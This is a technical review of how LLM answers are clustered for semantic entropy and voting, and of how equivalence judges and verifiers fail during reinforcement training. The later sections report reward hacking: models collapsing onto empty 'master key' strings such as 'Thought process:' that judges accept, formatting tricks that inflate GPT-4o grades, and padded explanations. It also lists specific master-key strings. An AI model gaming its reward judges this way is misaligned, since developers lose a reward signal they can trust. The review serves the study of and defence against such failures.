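votes(a) = Σᵢ 1[aᵢ = a]

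where 1[aᵢ = a] is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they do not. For numbers, the equals sign can mean ordinary equality. For free text it has to mean membership of the same cluster, so the vote is only as good as the clustering. This method improved on a single chain of reasoning for all four models that the researchers tried, and some developers now use the winning answer as a training reward.

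Kuhn and colleagues wanted a measure of the model's uncertainty as well as a winner. Entropy is the standard one: it is zero if one outcome is certain, and grows as the probability spreads over more outcomes. Computed over exact wordings, though, it counts a choice between "Paris" and "It's Paris" as real uncertainty. Semantic entropy first adds up the probabilities of all the wordings s in a cluster c, for a question x, and then takes the entropy over clusters:

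p(c | x) = Σ p(s | x), summed over the wordings s in c

SE(x) = −Σ p(c | x) log p(c | x), summed over the clusters c

In one of their examples, the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy over wordings is 0.94 nats (the unit of entropy when using natural logarithms). Grouping the two Paris answers into one cluster, with a combined probability of 0.9, lowers the entropy to 0.33 nats.

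The formula needs the probability that the model assigned to each answer, which companies do not always reveal. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, faced this with GPT-4, and replaced the probabilities with simple shares. If nᵢ of the n samples fall in cluster i, the discrete semantic entropy is

DSE(x) = −Σᵢ (nᵢ/n) log (nᵢ/n)

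The ten answers about Australia form clusters of 5, 3 and 2, so the shares are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the entropy is 1.03 nats. With ten samples, the entropy can range from 0, if all the answers mean the same thing, to 2.30, if they all differ in meaning.

Farquhar and colleagues tested whether high semantic entropy predicts wrong answers. They used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. Averaged over 30 combinations of models and tasks, with answers about a sentence long, semantic entropy scored 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over wordings and 0.698 for asking the model whether its own answer was true. The discrete version of semantic entropy did about as well as the full one.

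Two paragraphs rarely agree on every claim, so for biographies the researchers had a model split each one into separate claims and, for each claim, write questions that it would answer. They then sampled three new answers to each question, computed the entropy of these together with the original claim, and averaged over the questions. This detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 directly whether each claim was likely to be true.

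Semantic entropy can only catch errors that vary from sample to sample, which Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations. When asked which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets, a model sometimes gave the right answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, KRAS G12D. If the model had learned the wrong answer from its training data, it would have given that answer every time and the entropy would have been zero.

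Such consistent errors are common. Chejarla tested eight open models on six sets of questions. When a model's main answer was wrong, another random sample from the same model gave the same wrong answer between 41% and 77% of the time, depending on the task. A model from a different family repeated it only 19% to 44% of the time. Even when five samples from one model all agreed, 7.9% of the answers were wrong. These repeated errors also limit how much voting helps. Choosing the most common of ten samples raised accuracy only from 76.4% to 77.5%, while splitting the ten between two models raised it to 79.1%. Semantic entropy detected errors better when computed from three samples, two from one model and one from another, than from ten samples from a single model (0.849 against 0.829).

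### How grouping errors change the results

Errors in grouping affect the vote and the entropy differently, as the ten answers about Australia show.

| Grouping | Cluster sizes | Winner | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5, 3, 2 | Canberra, with 5 votes | 1.03 |
| Canberra answers split by wording | 3, 2, 2, 2, 1 | Sydney, with 3 votes | 1.56 |
| Sydney and Melbourne merged | 5, 5 | a tie | 0.69 |
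| Canberra and Sydney merged | 8, 2 | the mixed cluster, with 8 votes | 0.50 |
| Canberra split, Sydney and Melbourne merged | 5, 2, 2, 1 | Sydney and Melbourne, with 5 votes | 1.22 |

False splits raise the entropy and take votes away from any answer with many possible phrasings. Here the correct answer loses votes because the model varied its wording, while "Sydney" came out the same each time. False merges lower the entropy. In the fourth row, the mixed cluster wins easily, but the program could report either Canberra or Sydney, depending on which member it picks to represent the cluster.

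In the last row, the two errors partly cancel. The entropy of 1.22 is closer to the true value than with the split or the merge alone, but the winning cluster contains no correct answer. A clustering method can therefore give reasonable uncertainty scores while selecting wrong answers, so a developer who uses it for both purposes should test the scores and the selected answers separately.

A developer can also choose whether to risk more false merges or more false splits. In *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026) fine-tune several versions of one model and group two answers only if every version classifies them as equivalent. Requiring unanimity should make false merges rarer but false splits more common.

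### How well programs group answers

To check their classifier, Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 generated answers by hand for equivalence. The classifier was right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 95.5% on CoQA, which asks about a passage of text. But one clustering takes several comparisons, each of which could be wrong. Sorting the ten answers about Australia in the order above requires five comparisons between different strings, if the program reuses earlier results. If each comparison had a 92.7% chance of being right, independently of the others, all five would be right only 68% of the time.

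*SePer* (Dai, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared a similar classifier with a much larger set of human judgements. The classifier agreed with people on 87% to 97% of answers, depending on the questions and the model that answered them. A method that counts shared words agreed with people on 80% to 95%, and GPT-4 on 91% to 98%. However, these tests compared a generated answer with a reference answer, which is usually short and carefully worded, so two freely generated samples may be harder to compare.

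McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, tested the clusters directly. They collected 131 questions with several acceptable answers, such as "Name a continent on Earth", and sampled 100 responses to each from GPT-4o-mini. One person sorted the responses into groups, and the researchers compared these with the groups that several programs produced. Some programs converted each response into a vector, called an embedding, and grouped responses whose vectors lay within a set distance of one another. The table covers the questions for which the person found more than one meaning. Its last column gives normalised mutual information, which runs from 0 for unrelated groupings to 1 for identical ones.

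| Method | Pairs on which program and person agree | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Two-way entailment, GPT-4o-mini | 84% | 0.72 |
| Two-way entailment, NLI model | 85% | 0.64 |
| Embeddings, small distance (0.05) | 82% | 0.71 |
| Embeddings, large distance (0.15) | 66% | 0.27 |

The language model and the small classifier were about equally good at judging pairs of answers, but the language model's clusters were closer to the person's. Embeddings nearly matched both with the right distance cutoff but failed badly with a larger one, so the cutoff needs tuning. All these figures depend on one person's judgment of which answers are the same.

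Chejarla audited the merges made by an NLI model smaller than the one Kuhn and colleagues used. The model compared 297,463 pairs of short answers and merged 9,812 of them. One rater checked a random 200 of the merges, accepted 175, called 9 debatable and found 16, or 8%, clearly wrong. Ten of the 16 joined unrelated names, such as "kiwano" and "kiwi", or "bagpuss" and "casper". The audit doesn't measure false splits, because it did not sample the pairs that the model kept apart. Chejarla expects that a larger classifier would avoid most of the bad merges.

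In the same study, entailment clustering made error detection worse on short answers. Chejarla's default method for these was exact matching that ignored capitals, punctuation and articles. Switching to entailment lowered the AUROC of every agreement-based method by 1.1 to 2.6 points on the two short-answer question sets. For semantic entropy with five samples, it fell from 0.824 to 0.808. The wrong merges may have caused the drop, but Chejarla did not test this. When most answers are a single name, the classifier has few true paraphrases to find, and each wrong merge hides a real disagreement.

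This need not contradict the large gain that Farquhar and colleagues found, because their answers were whole sentences, which vary much more in wording. A result from McCabe and colleagues, who also used sentence-length answers, is harder to reconcile with theirs. They ranked 11 uncertainty measures by how well each flagged wrong answers from five open models. Ordinary entropy, which treats every wording as different, came third or fourth, and semantic entropy came seventh or lower. How much clustering helps seems to depend a lot on the models, the questions and the details of the calculation, so developers should compare it with exact matching on their own data before adopting it.

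### Entailment or the same fact

Some of the trouble may come from the test itself. Farquhar and colleagues describe a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, for which some samples gave 1998 and others 1 October 1998. Two-way entailment is correct by its own standard to separate these answers, because a year does not entail a date. Based on the resulting entropy, the method wrongly marked the answer as a confabulation, although the samples did not conflict.

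Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, argue that the main weakness of methods that group a model's own samples is how they compare answers. They divide each method into an operator, which compares two answers, and an aggregator, which combines the comparisons into one score. Most research has focused on aggregators, while the operators come from other tasks. They say the operator should instead test whether two answers state the same fact in reply to the question.

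To show what goes wrong, they ran existing operators on sets of 1,000 pairs:

- A general-purpose embedding model compared correct answers with copies in which only the key fact had changed. The average similarity was 0.91, presumably because an answer naming Madrid shares almost everything else with one naming Paris.
- The internal representations of a language model gave contradictory sentences with the same ending, such as "Paris is the capital" and "Madrid is the capital", an average of 0.87.
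- An NLI model compared short correct answers with much longer ones, for example "It is Paris" with a full sentence naming Paris as the capital. These pairs averaged only 0.29, although both answers say the same thing.

The low average NLI score in the diagnostic on answers of different lengths is compatible with the agreement of 87% or more that Dai and colleagues measured, even though their pairs also included short references and long responses. They counted a match when the score passed a threshold, so a low average for matching pairs does little harm if non-matching pairs score lower still. The diagnostic contained only matching pairs and does not give an error rate. It does show that the scores are badly scaled for this purpose and that a strict cut-off would cause many false splits.

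Hoche and colleagues then trained their own operator. They sampled several answers per question from Llama-3.1-8B and had a larger model mark each one correct or incorrect. From these they built triplets: a correct answer a, a second correct answer a⁺ and an incorrect one a⁻, all to the same question. An encoder reads the question with one answer and returns a vector, and the similarity s of two answers is the inner product of their vectors. Training minimises

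max(0, s(a, a⁻) − s(a, a⁺) + 0.2)

which is zero once the two correct answers are more similar to each other than the correct and incorrect ones are, by a margin of at least 0.2. The encoder thus learns to ignore wording and length, which vary among correct answers, and to attend to the fact that makes an answer right or wrong. It also reads each answer once, so ten answers take 10 runs instead of up to 90.

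Replacing the standard operators with this one improved results in 120 of 126 settings. The best combination reached an average AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.68 for the strongest existing method. The gain appeared with nearly every aggregator, so I find it fairly convincing that the operator had been limiting their performance.

The training data has two weak points, however. The first is the assumption that all correct answers to a question mean the same, which is false for "Name a continent on Earth". The second is that every triplet compares a correct answer with something else, so the encoder is never trained to separate two different wrong answers, such as "Sydney" and "Melbourne". Merging those two lowers the entropy from 1.03 to 0.69. The encoder may well generalise to such pairs, since it improved error detection on data it had not seen, but an average AUROC doesn't show how often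 it gets them right.

Testing whether two answers state the same fact would also bring back the problem with Chejarla's date rule, because a year would match any date within it. Two-way entailment avoids this by requiring each answer to imply the other, and a year doesn't imply a specific date.

### Noisy judges and small samples

Because every judge makes mistakes, Liu proposed a statistical way to correct for them in 2025. Liu assumes that the judge returns "same" with probability p if two texts are equivalent and with a lower probability q if they are not, whatever the texts mean. The program has the judge compare every pair, links the pairs judged "same", and uses spectral clustering to find groups with many links inside them and few between them. The order of the samples then makes no difference, and the other verdicts outweigh an occasional wrong one. Liu proves that under these assumptions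 the error from clustering shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n as the number of texts n grows. The program needs the number of groups, or an estimate of it.

But a judge's mistakes are rarely random in this way. A classifier that confuses Sydney with Melbourne will do so for all six Sydney-Melbourne pairs, so all five answers will be linked to one another as a single group. Ten of the 16 clearly wrong merges in Chejarla's audit were of this kind, joining different short names.

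Two mathematical papers from 2026 work out what such patterns cost. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Pair-Dependent Judge Errors Change the Minimax Rate of Semantic Entropy*, let the judge's error rate depend on which two meanings it compares. For answers with meanings a and b,

P(judge says "same") = q + Δ·M(a, b)

Here q is a base rate, the table M lists how far each pair of meanings departs from it, and Δ sets the overall strength of the signal. The analysis assumes that there are three meanings and that the overseer knows q, M and Δ exactly.

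A judge's known errors are hard to correct because the overseer can't observe which meaning an answer has, and so can't determine which error rate applies to it. If the judge often labels pairs "same", most answers may share one meaning, or they may be spread over two meanings that the judge tends to confuse. To distinguish these cases, the overseer has to look at patterns among more than two answers, such as how often the judge matches one answer with three others. For some judges, two distributions of meanings with different entropies produce the same averages in every useful pattern of up to four answers, so the overseer needs patterns of five to tell them apart. Larger patterns are noisier, so they require more samples or a better judge.

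Whether a judge's errors depend on the pair being compared affects how weak the judge can be before no method can recover the entropy, even with unlimited samples. If the errors are the same for all meanings, recovery requires the judge's signal, Δ, to shrink more slowly than n^(−3/4) as the number of samples n grows. If they depend on the pair, the limit is n^(−2/3) for some judges and n^(−5/8) for others. With 10,000 samples, and ignoring constants, these limits are about 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003, so errors that depend on the pair may require a signal up to three times as strong.

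Yu and Liu (2026), in *Meaning-Dependent Judge Sensitivity Changes the Minimax Rate of Semantic Entropy*, study a judge that wrongly merges any two different meanings at the same rate but recognises paraphrases of some meanings more reliably than others. This could happen if one answer is usually short and another long. For three meanings, the limit is again n^(−5/8) for almost every such judge. This holds even if the judge is at least as good on every meaning as one with uniform errors. Extra skill on some meanings makes the verdicts harder to interpret as a whole, because a high rate of "same" may only mean that the most common answer is easy to recognise.

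These limits apply to very weak judges and very large samples, with nΔ² close to zero, and have little direct bearing on ordinary use. For example, a judge that says "same" for 90% of equivalent pairs and 10% of others has a Δ of about 0.8, so even ten samples give an nΔ² of 6.4. Still, a judge's accuracy alone does not determine how far off the entropy will be in ordinary use. Two judges that are both right 93% of the time can distort it differently, depending on which answers they confuse, and in practice nobody knows a judge's error rates exactly.

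Small samples cause a separate error, because rare meanings may not appear at all. McCabe and colleagues found that discrete semantic entropy from ten samples is on average too low, compared with the value from 100. Under a simple model in which a few meanings are common and the rest increasingly rare, ten samples will probably miss at least one as soon as there are more than four. Ecologists have the same problem when they estimate how many species live in a forest from those they happened to catch. One of their methods, due to Good and Turing, uses the number of species seen only once. With k clusters among n samples, f of them containing a single answer, it estimates the total number of meanings as

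k·n / (n − f)

In the Australia example, correct clustering gives three clusters, each with more than one answer, so the estimate is three. If the program splits the Canberra answers by wording, it finds five clusters, one of which contains a single answer, and the estimate rises to 5.6. Correcting for missing meanings therefore increases the error caused by false splits. Even so, two improved estimates of the number of meanings were among the best measures in McCabe and colleagues' ranking.

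### Graded alternatives

The only other measure with a claim to first place in that ranking was kernel language entropy, which avoids clusters altogether. Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Language Entropy*, replace them with a matrix K that records how similar each answer is to every other. In the version that McCabe and colleagues tested, each direction of an NLI comparison adds 1 for entailment, 0.5 for neutral and 0 for contradiction. A mathematical function called a heat kernel then spreads the similarity along chains of related answers. The measure is the von Neumann entropy, a quantity from quantum physics. If the eigenvalues of K are λ₁ to λₙ, scaled to sum to one, it is

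VNE(K) = −Σᵢ λᵢ log λᵢ

This is the ordinary entropy formula with eigenvalues in place of cluster shares. In the simplest case, each entry of K is the similarity of two answers divided by n. If the similarity is 1 within each cluster and 0 between clusters, the non-zero eigenvalues for the Australian example are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the entropy is again 1.03.

The advantage appears when the judge is unsure. If it gives "Sydney" and "Melbourne" a similarity of 0.5, a clustering program still has to count them as either the same or different, and wrongly counting them as the same lowers the entropy to 0.69. With the graded score, the eigenvalues are 0.50, 0.38 and 0.12 and the entropy is 0.97, close to the correct value. A score of 0.5 does more harm when the answers are paraphrases. If the judge gives each pair of the three wordings of "Canberra" that score, the entropy is 1.45, not much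 better than the 1.56 from splitting them completely.

A graded measure also does not sort answers into clusters, so it cannot be used to pick the most common answer or to show a reviewer which answers disagree. Someone has to choose the kernel and a parameter that controls how far the similarity spreads, and the result is harder to interpret than a count of meanings.

Grading also doesn't help when the judge gives high similarity scores to answers that contradict each other. Hoche and colleagues measured an average similarity of 0.91 for such answers. If an embedding model gave that score to each pair of the three cities, the entropy of the ten answers would be about 0.25 nats, and the model that produced them would look almost certain even though half of them were wrong.

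## What training does to an equivalence judge

The error rates in the last two sections are for judges that checked a fixed set of responses. When a judge supplies the reward in training, its verdicts change the model's responses, and a mistake that almost never occurs at the start can end up in nearly every verdict. How likely this is depends more on whether the model can learn to cause the judge's errors than on how many errors the judge makes.

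### Uniform errors and a string that pays

Suppose that a verifier accepts every wrong response with probability f and rejects every correct one with probability m. A model with true accuracy a then earns an average reward of

f + (1 − f − m)·a

Gupta and Joshi use this formula to organise the findings of 58 studies. If the verifier accepts 2% of wrong responses and 90% of correct ones, a model that is right half the time earns an average reward of 0.02 + 0.88 × 0.5 = 0.46. Raising its accuracy by ten percentage points raises that reward by 0.088. Adding the constant f doesn't affect training, because the algorithm only compares each response with the average of its group. These errors therefore weaken the learning signal, but they reverse it only if f and m add up to more than 1.

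Some models tolerate a lot of this noise. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers inverted the rewards for 40% of the questions, which by the formula leaves a fifth of the signal. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% of the rewards inverted. The formula doesn't predict this collapse because it gives only the average direction of learning, not the stability of a particular training run.

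Now suppose the same verifier accepts the string "Thought process:" 67% of the time, whatever the question. The string doesn't answer any question, so every acceptance is a false merge. As long as the model rarely writes it, the measured false-positive rate stays near 2%. But a model that always writes it earns an average reward of 0.67, compared with 0.46 for real attempts. Real attempts earn more only once the model's accuracy exceeds 74%, which may never happen on hard problems. At 10% accuracy, they earn about 0.11.

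Ordinary sampling during training can produce the string. If the model writes it once in 10,000 responses, a run with four responses to each of 30,000 problems will contain it about 12 times, even before reinforcement makes it more common. If it appears in one of four responses to a hard problem and the verifier accepts only that response, that response is the only one above the group's average. The update then makes the string more likely on other problems as well as this one. The string works equally well on all of them, whereas learning that the answer to one counting problem is 432 does little for the next. As the model writes the string more often, it is rewarded more often, and its use of the string grows faster.

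Egashira and colleagues tested this by planting triggers in the verifier for a set of arithmetic tasks. According to Gupta and Joshi, the damage depended on the extra reward from the trigger multiplied by how often the model produced it before training. Accuracy ended at 0.6% with a verifier that wrongly rewarded the word "python", compared with 85.6% with a clean verifier. The model did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time, because it added too little reward.

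### Master keys

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found a natural blind spot when a training run went wrong. They were training Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, with rewards from the much larger Qwen2.5-72B, which judged each response against a reference answer. The responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (the word pieces that a model reads and writes). When the researchers gave the trained model 5,000 other questions, its entire output was "Thought Process:" in 94.3% of cases and "Let's solve this problem step by step." in another 3.0%. The judge marked about 90% of these outputs correct.

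To find out how common the flaw was, the researchers picked ten master keys, responses without any content. Four were a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. Three were English openers: "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step." and "Solution". The last three were words for "solution" in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. The researchers gave each judge every key as a response to every question in five test sets. Two sets, Multi-subject RLVR and NaturalReasoning, cover general subjects, and the other three cover mathematics, from primary school (GSM8K) to competitions (AIME). The researchers prompted general-purpose judges to answer "no" if a solution was unclear or incomplete.

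The table shows how often each judge accepted a master key, as a percentage averaged over the ten keys. The last column shows each judge's highest rate for any one key on any one test set.

| Judge | Multi-subject RLVR | Natural-Reasoning | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 66.2 | 76.6 | 83.4 | 87.7 | 89.1 | 95.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4 | 62.3 | 87.6 | 78.7 | 54.0 | 90.9 |
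| GPT-4o | 10.4 | 20.2 | 21.5 | 17.5 | 3.6 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0 | 15.2 | 12.8 | 22.1 | 3.9 | 31.0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7 | 2.6 | 4.7 | 25.6 | 28.2 | 57.7 |
| General-Verifier | 4.6 | 6.1 | 9.4 | 13.8 | 14.7 | 87.0 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.9 | 4.8 | 17.6 | 6.3 | 0.4 | 37.3 |
| Multi-sub RM | 0.1 | 5.2 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 11.5 |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.9 |

The 67% in the example above is the rate at which Qwen2.5-72B accepted "Thought process:" on Multi-subject RLVR. Some strong judges did far better on the same test set. The highest rate for any key was 3.4% with o1 and 4.1% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But a judge that does well on one kind of question can do badly on another. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted a blank space as the answer to 57.7% of the MATH problems. All these judges date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates for current models may be different.

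When a judge supplies rewards, its worst case matters more than its average, because training favours whichever key earns the most reward. General-Verifier, a model trained specifically to check answers, rejected most keys nearly every time but accepted "Thought process:" on 87.0% of AIME problems. Chance also affects whether training collapses. Gupta and Joshi describe a study with ten training runs on MATH that differed only in their random seed. Five of them collapsed within about 170 steps, mostly onto empty outputs.

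An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the problem, because Qwen2.5-72B agreed closely with the majority verdict of five human annotators on 500 normal responses (a Cohen's kappa of 0.88). Within the Qwen2.5 family, the models with 32 and 72 billion parameters were easier to fool than those with 7 and 14 billion, which combined good agreement with few false merges. Zhao and colleagues suspect that a large judge tends to solve the problem itself and then compare the reference with its own solution instead of with the response. This would resemble the errors that Lee and colleagues found, where judges decided whether an answer was true when asked whether it matched.

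Obvious defences did not work reliably. Blocking the ten keys would leave many others that work. The researchers searched about 1.5 million short texts for ones similar to the English openers and found more keys, including "Let's do this step by step.", which fooled GPT-4o on half of the GSM8K problems. Having judges reason first and taking the majority of five verdicts reduced Qwen2.5-72B's false merges on Multi-subject RLVR from 51.4% to 5.3%, but raised Qwen2.5-7B's on GSM8K from 12.8% to 87.6%.

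Adding training data did work. Zhao and colleagues started with an existing set of 160,000 responses, each with a verdict. They took 20,000 of its questions, had GPT-4o-mini write a step-by-step solution to each, and kept only the first sentence of each solution. A typical first sentence stated that the problem required finding the mode, median and average of some donations. They labelled all these fragments as wrong, made sure that none was among the ten keys, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the combined set of 180,000. The resulting judge, Master-RM-7B, accepted a master key 0.1% of the time on average, and its agreement with people on normal responses was as good as GPT-4o's.

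The fragments account for only part of the improvement, though. Multi-sub RM, which started from the same model and was trained on only the original 160,000 examples, already averaged 1.1%, compared with 12.6% for Qwen2.5-7B without fine-tuning. Adding the fragments mainly removed the remaining weak spots, such as a rate of about 11% for several keys on NaturalReasoning. The tests used fixed strings, and training a model against Master-RM-7B could expose other weaknesses, perhaps at the end of a response, where phrases that sound like double-checking might have a similar effect. Zhao and colleagues leave such phrases to future work.

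### Hiding the question

Another defence is to show the judge only the response and the reference. Without the question, the judge cannot solve the problem itself and has to compare a response such as "Thought process:" with a reference such as "432". For Qwen2.5-72B, this lowered the average rate of false merges from 87.6% to 0.0% on GSM8K, from 54.0% to 0.0% on AIME and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH. On NaturalReasoning, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%.

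Outside mathematics, however, a judge often needs the question, as in the example of the retiring teachers, so Zhao and colleagues recommend hiding it only for mathematics. Hiding the question also protected Qwen2.5-72B least in open-ended subjects, where the judge needs the question most. One compromise would be to check first, without the question, whether the response contains an answer at all, and then make the comparison with the question included. This would stop empty responses but not wrong answers presented persuasively.

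### A formatting style that raised scores

*When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes a case of that second kind. Su trained each of four models with four mixtures of rewards, 16 runs in all. In one run, Qwen3-4B trained only on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, and GPT-4o compared each answer with the reference. Nothing unusual happened for about 400 steps. Then, within a few hundred steps, the share of answers GPT-4o judged correct rose from about 30% to 95% on HotpotQA and from about 5% to 95% on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions the model had never trained on. None of the other 15 runs behaved like this.

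The model had not learned the facts. At the end of training, Su searched the responses to 150 SimpleQA questions for the reference answer or its main words. GPT-4o judged 31.3% of the responses correct, but only 6.7% contained either, slightly fewer than the 8.0% before training. Su does not explain why the judged score is so much lower here than the 95% on the training curve, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the gap between the judge and the reference is clear at either figure. Random noise in the grading doesn't explain the gap, because GPT-4o's scores varied by only two points when it graded the same responses five times.

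Training had changed the style of the responses. They were longer, with headings, bold text and bullet points, and on HotpotQA 55% of them had an invented section called "Key context". To test whether style alone could raise a score, Su asked GPT-4o to reformat the untrained model's responses in this way without changing the answers. The share judged correct on SimpleQA rose from 5.3% to 17.3%, and to 20.0% when GPT-5 did the reformatting. The test probably overstates the effect of formatting, because a model that rewrites an answer may also correct it. It is unclear by how much, since Su does not report how many of the reformatted responses contained the reference answer.

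SimpleQA was meant to be an independent test, but the same judge graded both it and the training answers, so the trick also worked on the test, even though the questions were new to the model. The much cruder word search exposed the trick because its weaknesses were different from the judge's.

Su later replaced the long grading prompt, which had worked examples and rules for special cases, with five lines asking whether the two answers were semantically equivalent. No run has exploited the new judge so far. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because only one run in 16 exploited the old one. If the new prompt were just as vulnerable, there would still be about a 28% chance that none of 20 further runs would exploit it.

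### Which flaws a model exploits

In these cases the researchers noticed the exploit afterwards and had to reconstruct it. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, 2026) instead built a task in which a program can compute the true reward of every response, then trained models against verifiers they had deliberately damaged.

The task is to explain why an access policy allowed or blocked an agent's action. Each decision depends on ten features, such as the tool, the user's role and the target domain. There are only 124,416 combinations of feature values, so a program can list every minimal set of features that settles a given decision. The model has to name the features responsible for the decision. Its true score combines precision, the share of the named features that matter, with recall, the share of a sufficient set that it names. The score falls if the explanation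 is too long or states the wrong decision. The verifier compares reasons instead of final answers, but it still has to decide whether the explanation matches a known truth.

The researchers trained a four-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against each verifier, while the exact verifier scored every response without influencing the training. The model's true score started at 0.731. Where the table gives two final scores, they come from two runs.

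| Verifier used for training | Its flaw | True score at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | none | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | does not penalise superfluous features | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | does not penalise superfluous features | 0.692 |
| Outcome only | checks the decision and ignores the reasons | 0.714 |
| Noise, 5% | misreads each feature with 5% probability | 0.821 |
| Noise, 15% | misreads each feature with 15% probability | 0.678, 0.648 |
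| Noise, 30% | misreads each feature with 30% probability | 0.641 |
| Coarse categories | cannot tell some related features apart | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Outdated policy | lacks one of the policy's rules | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language model | a model picks out the named features | 0.865 |

The model exploited both the sufficiency and recall-only verifiers by padding its explanations with superfluous features. If a verifier doesn't penalize these, naming nearly every feature is a safe way to include the right ones. In one sufficiency run, the average number of named features rose from 5.1 to 8.6, and a typical late explanation named eight when three determined the outcome. In the other, the sufficiency verifier's score reached 0.940 on new cases while the true score fell to 0.667. The explanations didn't get longer, so a check on length would have missed the problem.

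An answer checker has the same flaw if it accepts any response that contains the reference, since a model can then list every plausible answer. Saparina and Lapata guard against this by penalizing extra answers.

The other harmful verifiers failed without being exploited. Under the outcome-only verifier, almost every response stated the right decision and got full reward, so 137 of the 150 steps gave the model nothing to learn from. Noise of 15% or more did about as much damage as padding. At 15%, with ten features, about 80% of responses contain at least one misreading. The true score ended below its starting point, so the noise did more than slow learning.

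The coarse and outdated verifiers did little or no harm, even though the outdated one scored responses far below their true value, because they still mostly ranked better explanations above worse ones. The training algorithm uses little besides that ranking. Arunkumar and colleagues therefore suggest testing a verifier before training by measuring how often it prefers the worse of two responses, counting a tie as half an error. This error rate was 50% for the outcome-only verifier, no better than chance, and 21% for the sufficiency verifier. Errors that made scores too high did more damage than errors that made them too low.

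These rankings held up better than the effect sizes. When the researchers repeated the experiment with other software and a second model, the sufficiency verifier did harm in all ten runs, but the loss was between 0.02 and 0.10, compared with 0.22 originally. The good result for the language-model judge comes from a single run in which it had to pick out named features. That task is narrower than deciding whether two free-form answers mean the same thing, and the result is weak evidence about the judges that accepted master keys.

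No exact verifier exists for free-form responses, so Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used a panel of three stronger models instead. They trained a model on medical and scientific questions, with a verifier that checked each response against a list of criteria. Every 25 steps, they measured the share of the verifier's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

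Many of these errors were ordinary false merges. In 29% of cases the verifier matched a response to a criterion too loosely, for example by accepting a related concept as equivalent or by checking only that the topic was right. In the others it credited a response that met only part of a criterion, or read something into the text that wasn't there. The proportions hardly changed during training. The model in training needed only to produce more of the near-misses that the verifier was already accepting, not to find a new way to fool it.

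### Rewards from a majority vote

A better judge would fix or at least reduce all the failures above, but it would not help when the reward comes from agreement among the model's own answers. This method uses the winner of a self-consistency vote as the reference answer, so developers can train on questions without known answers.

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* that a model rewarded for agreement among its answers could get full reward by answering "0" to every mathematics problem. A model that gives the correct answer 60% of the time earns 0.6 on average, while one that always answers "0" earns 1. The equivalence verdicts are all correct, because every "0" matches every other. The mistake is to treat agreement as a sign of truth when the model can produce agreement without solving the problems.

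Zhang and colleagues offer this as an illustration, and a model would not learn it the way it learns a master key. A master key earns reward even when it is rare, but an occasional "0" earns nothing unless "0" is already the most common answer to that problem. This can happen on hard problems, where answers vary so much that one given three times out of 16 may be the most common. Each update then makes that answer more common. Once all the answers agree, every response gets the same reward, so the algorithm has nothing to compare and no update moves the model away from the answer, whether it is right or wrong.

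Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) observed something close to the extreme case in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, where they trained several models this way on 1,024 problems. Qwen2.5-3B improved on science questions for a while, then collapsed after 500 steps as it converged on a single output. Only the models with extra mathematical pretraining improved.

A milder form is easier to overlook. In *From the Inside Out*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on the 2024 AIME problems, once with majority votes and once with the true answers. Agreement among the samples rose much faster with voting, and accuracy levelled off around step 125, soon after agreement reached its maximum. Final accuracy was 22.1% with voting and 62.7% with true answers. The second model was tested on problems whose answers it had trained on, so its score is an upper bound rather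 than a fair comparison.

Average accuracy can rise while the model gets worse on many problems. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, followed individual problems through training. Across three models and two test sets, accuracy declined on 21.6% of the problems, while only 0.7% were newly learned. On MATH-500, Llama-3.2-3B got worse on 53.8% of the problems, yet its average accuracy rose from 43.9% to 52.1%, mainly because it became more reliable on problems it could already solve. Accuracy rarely recovered on problems where it had fallen. Stronger models were damaged much less, with Qwen3-4B getting worse on 0.8% of the MATH-500 problems.

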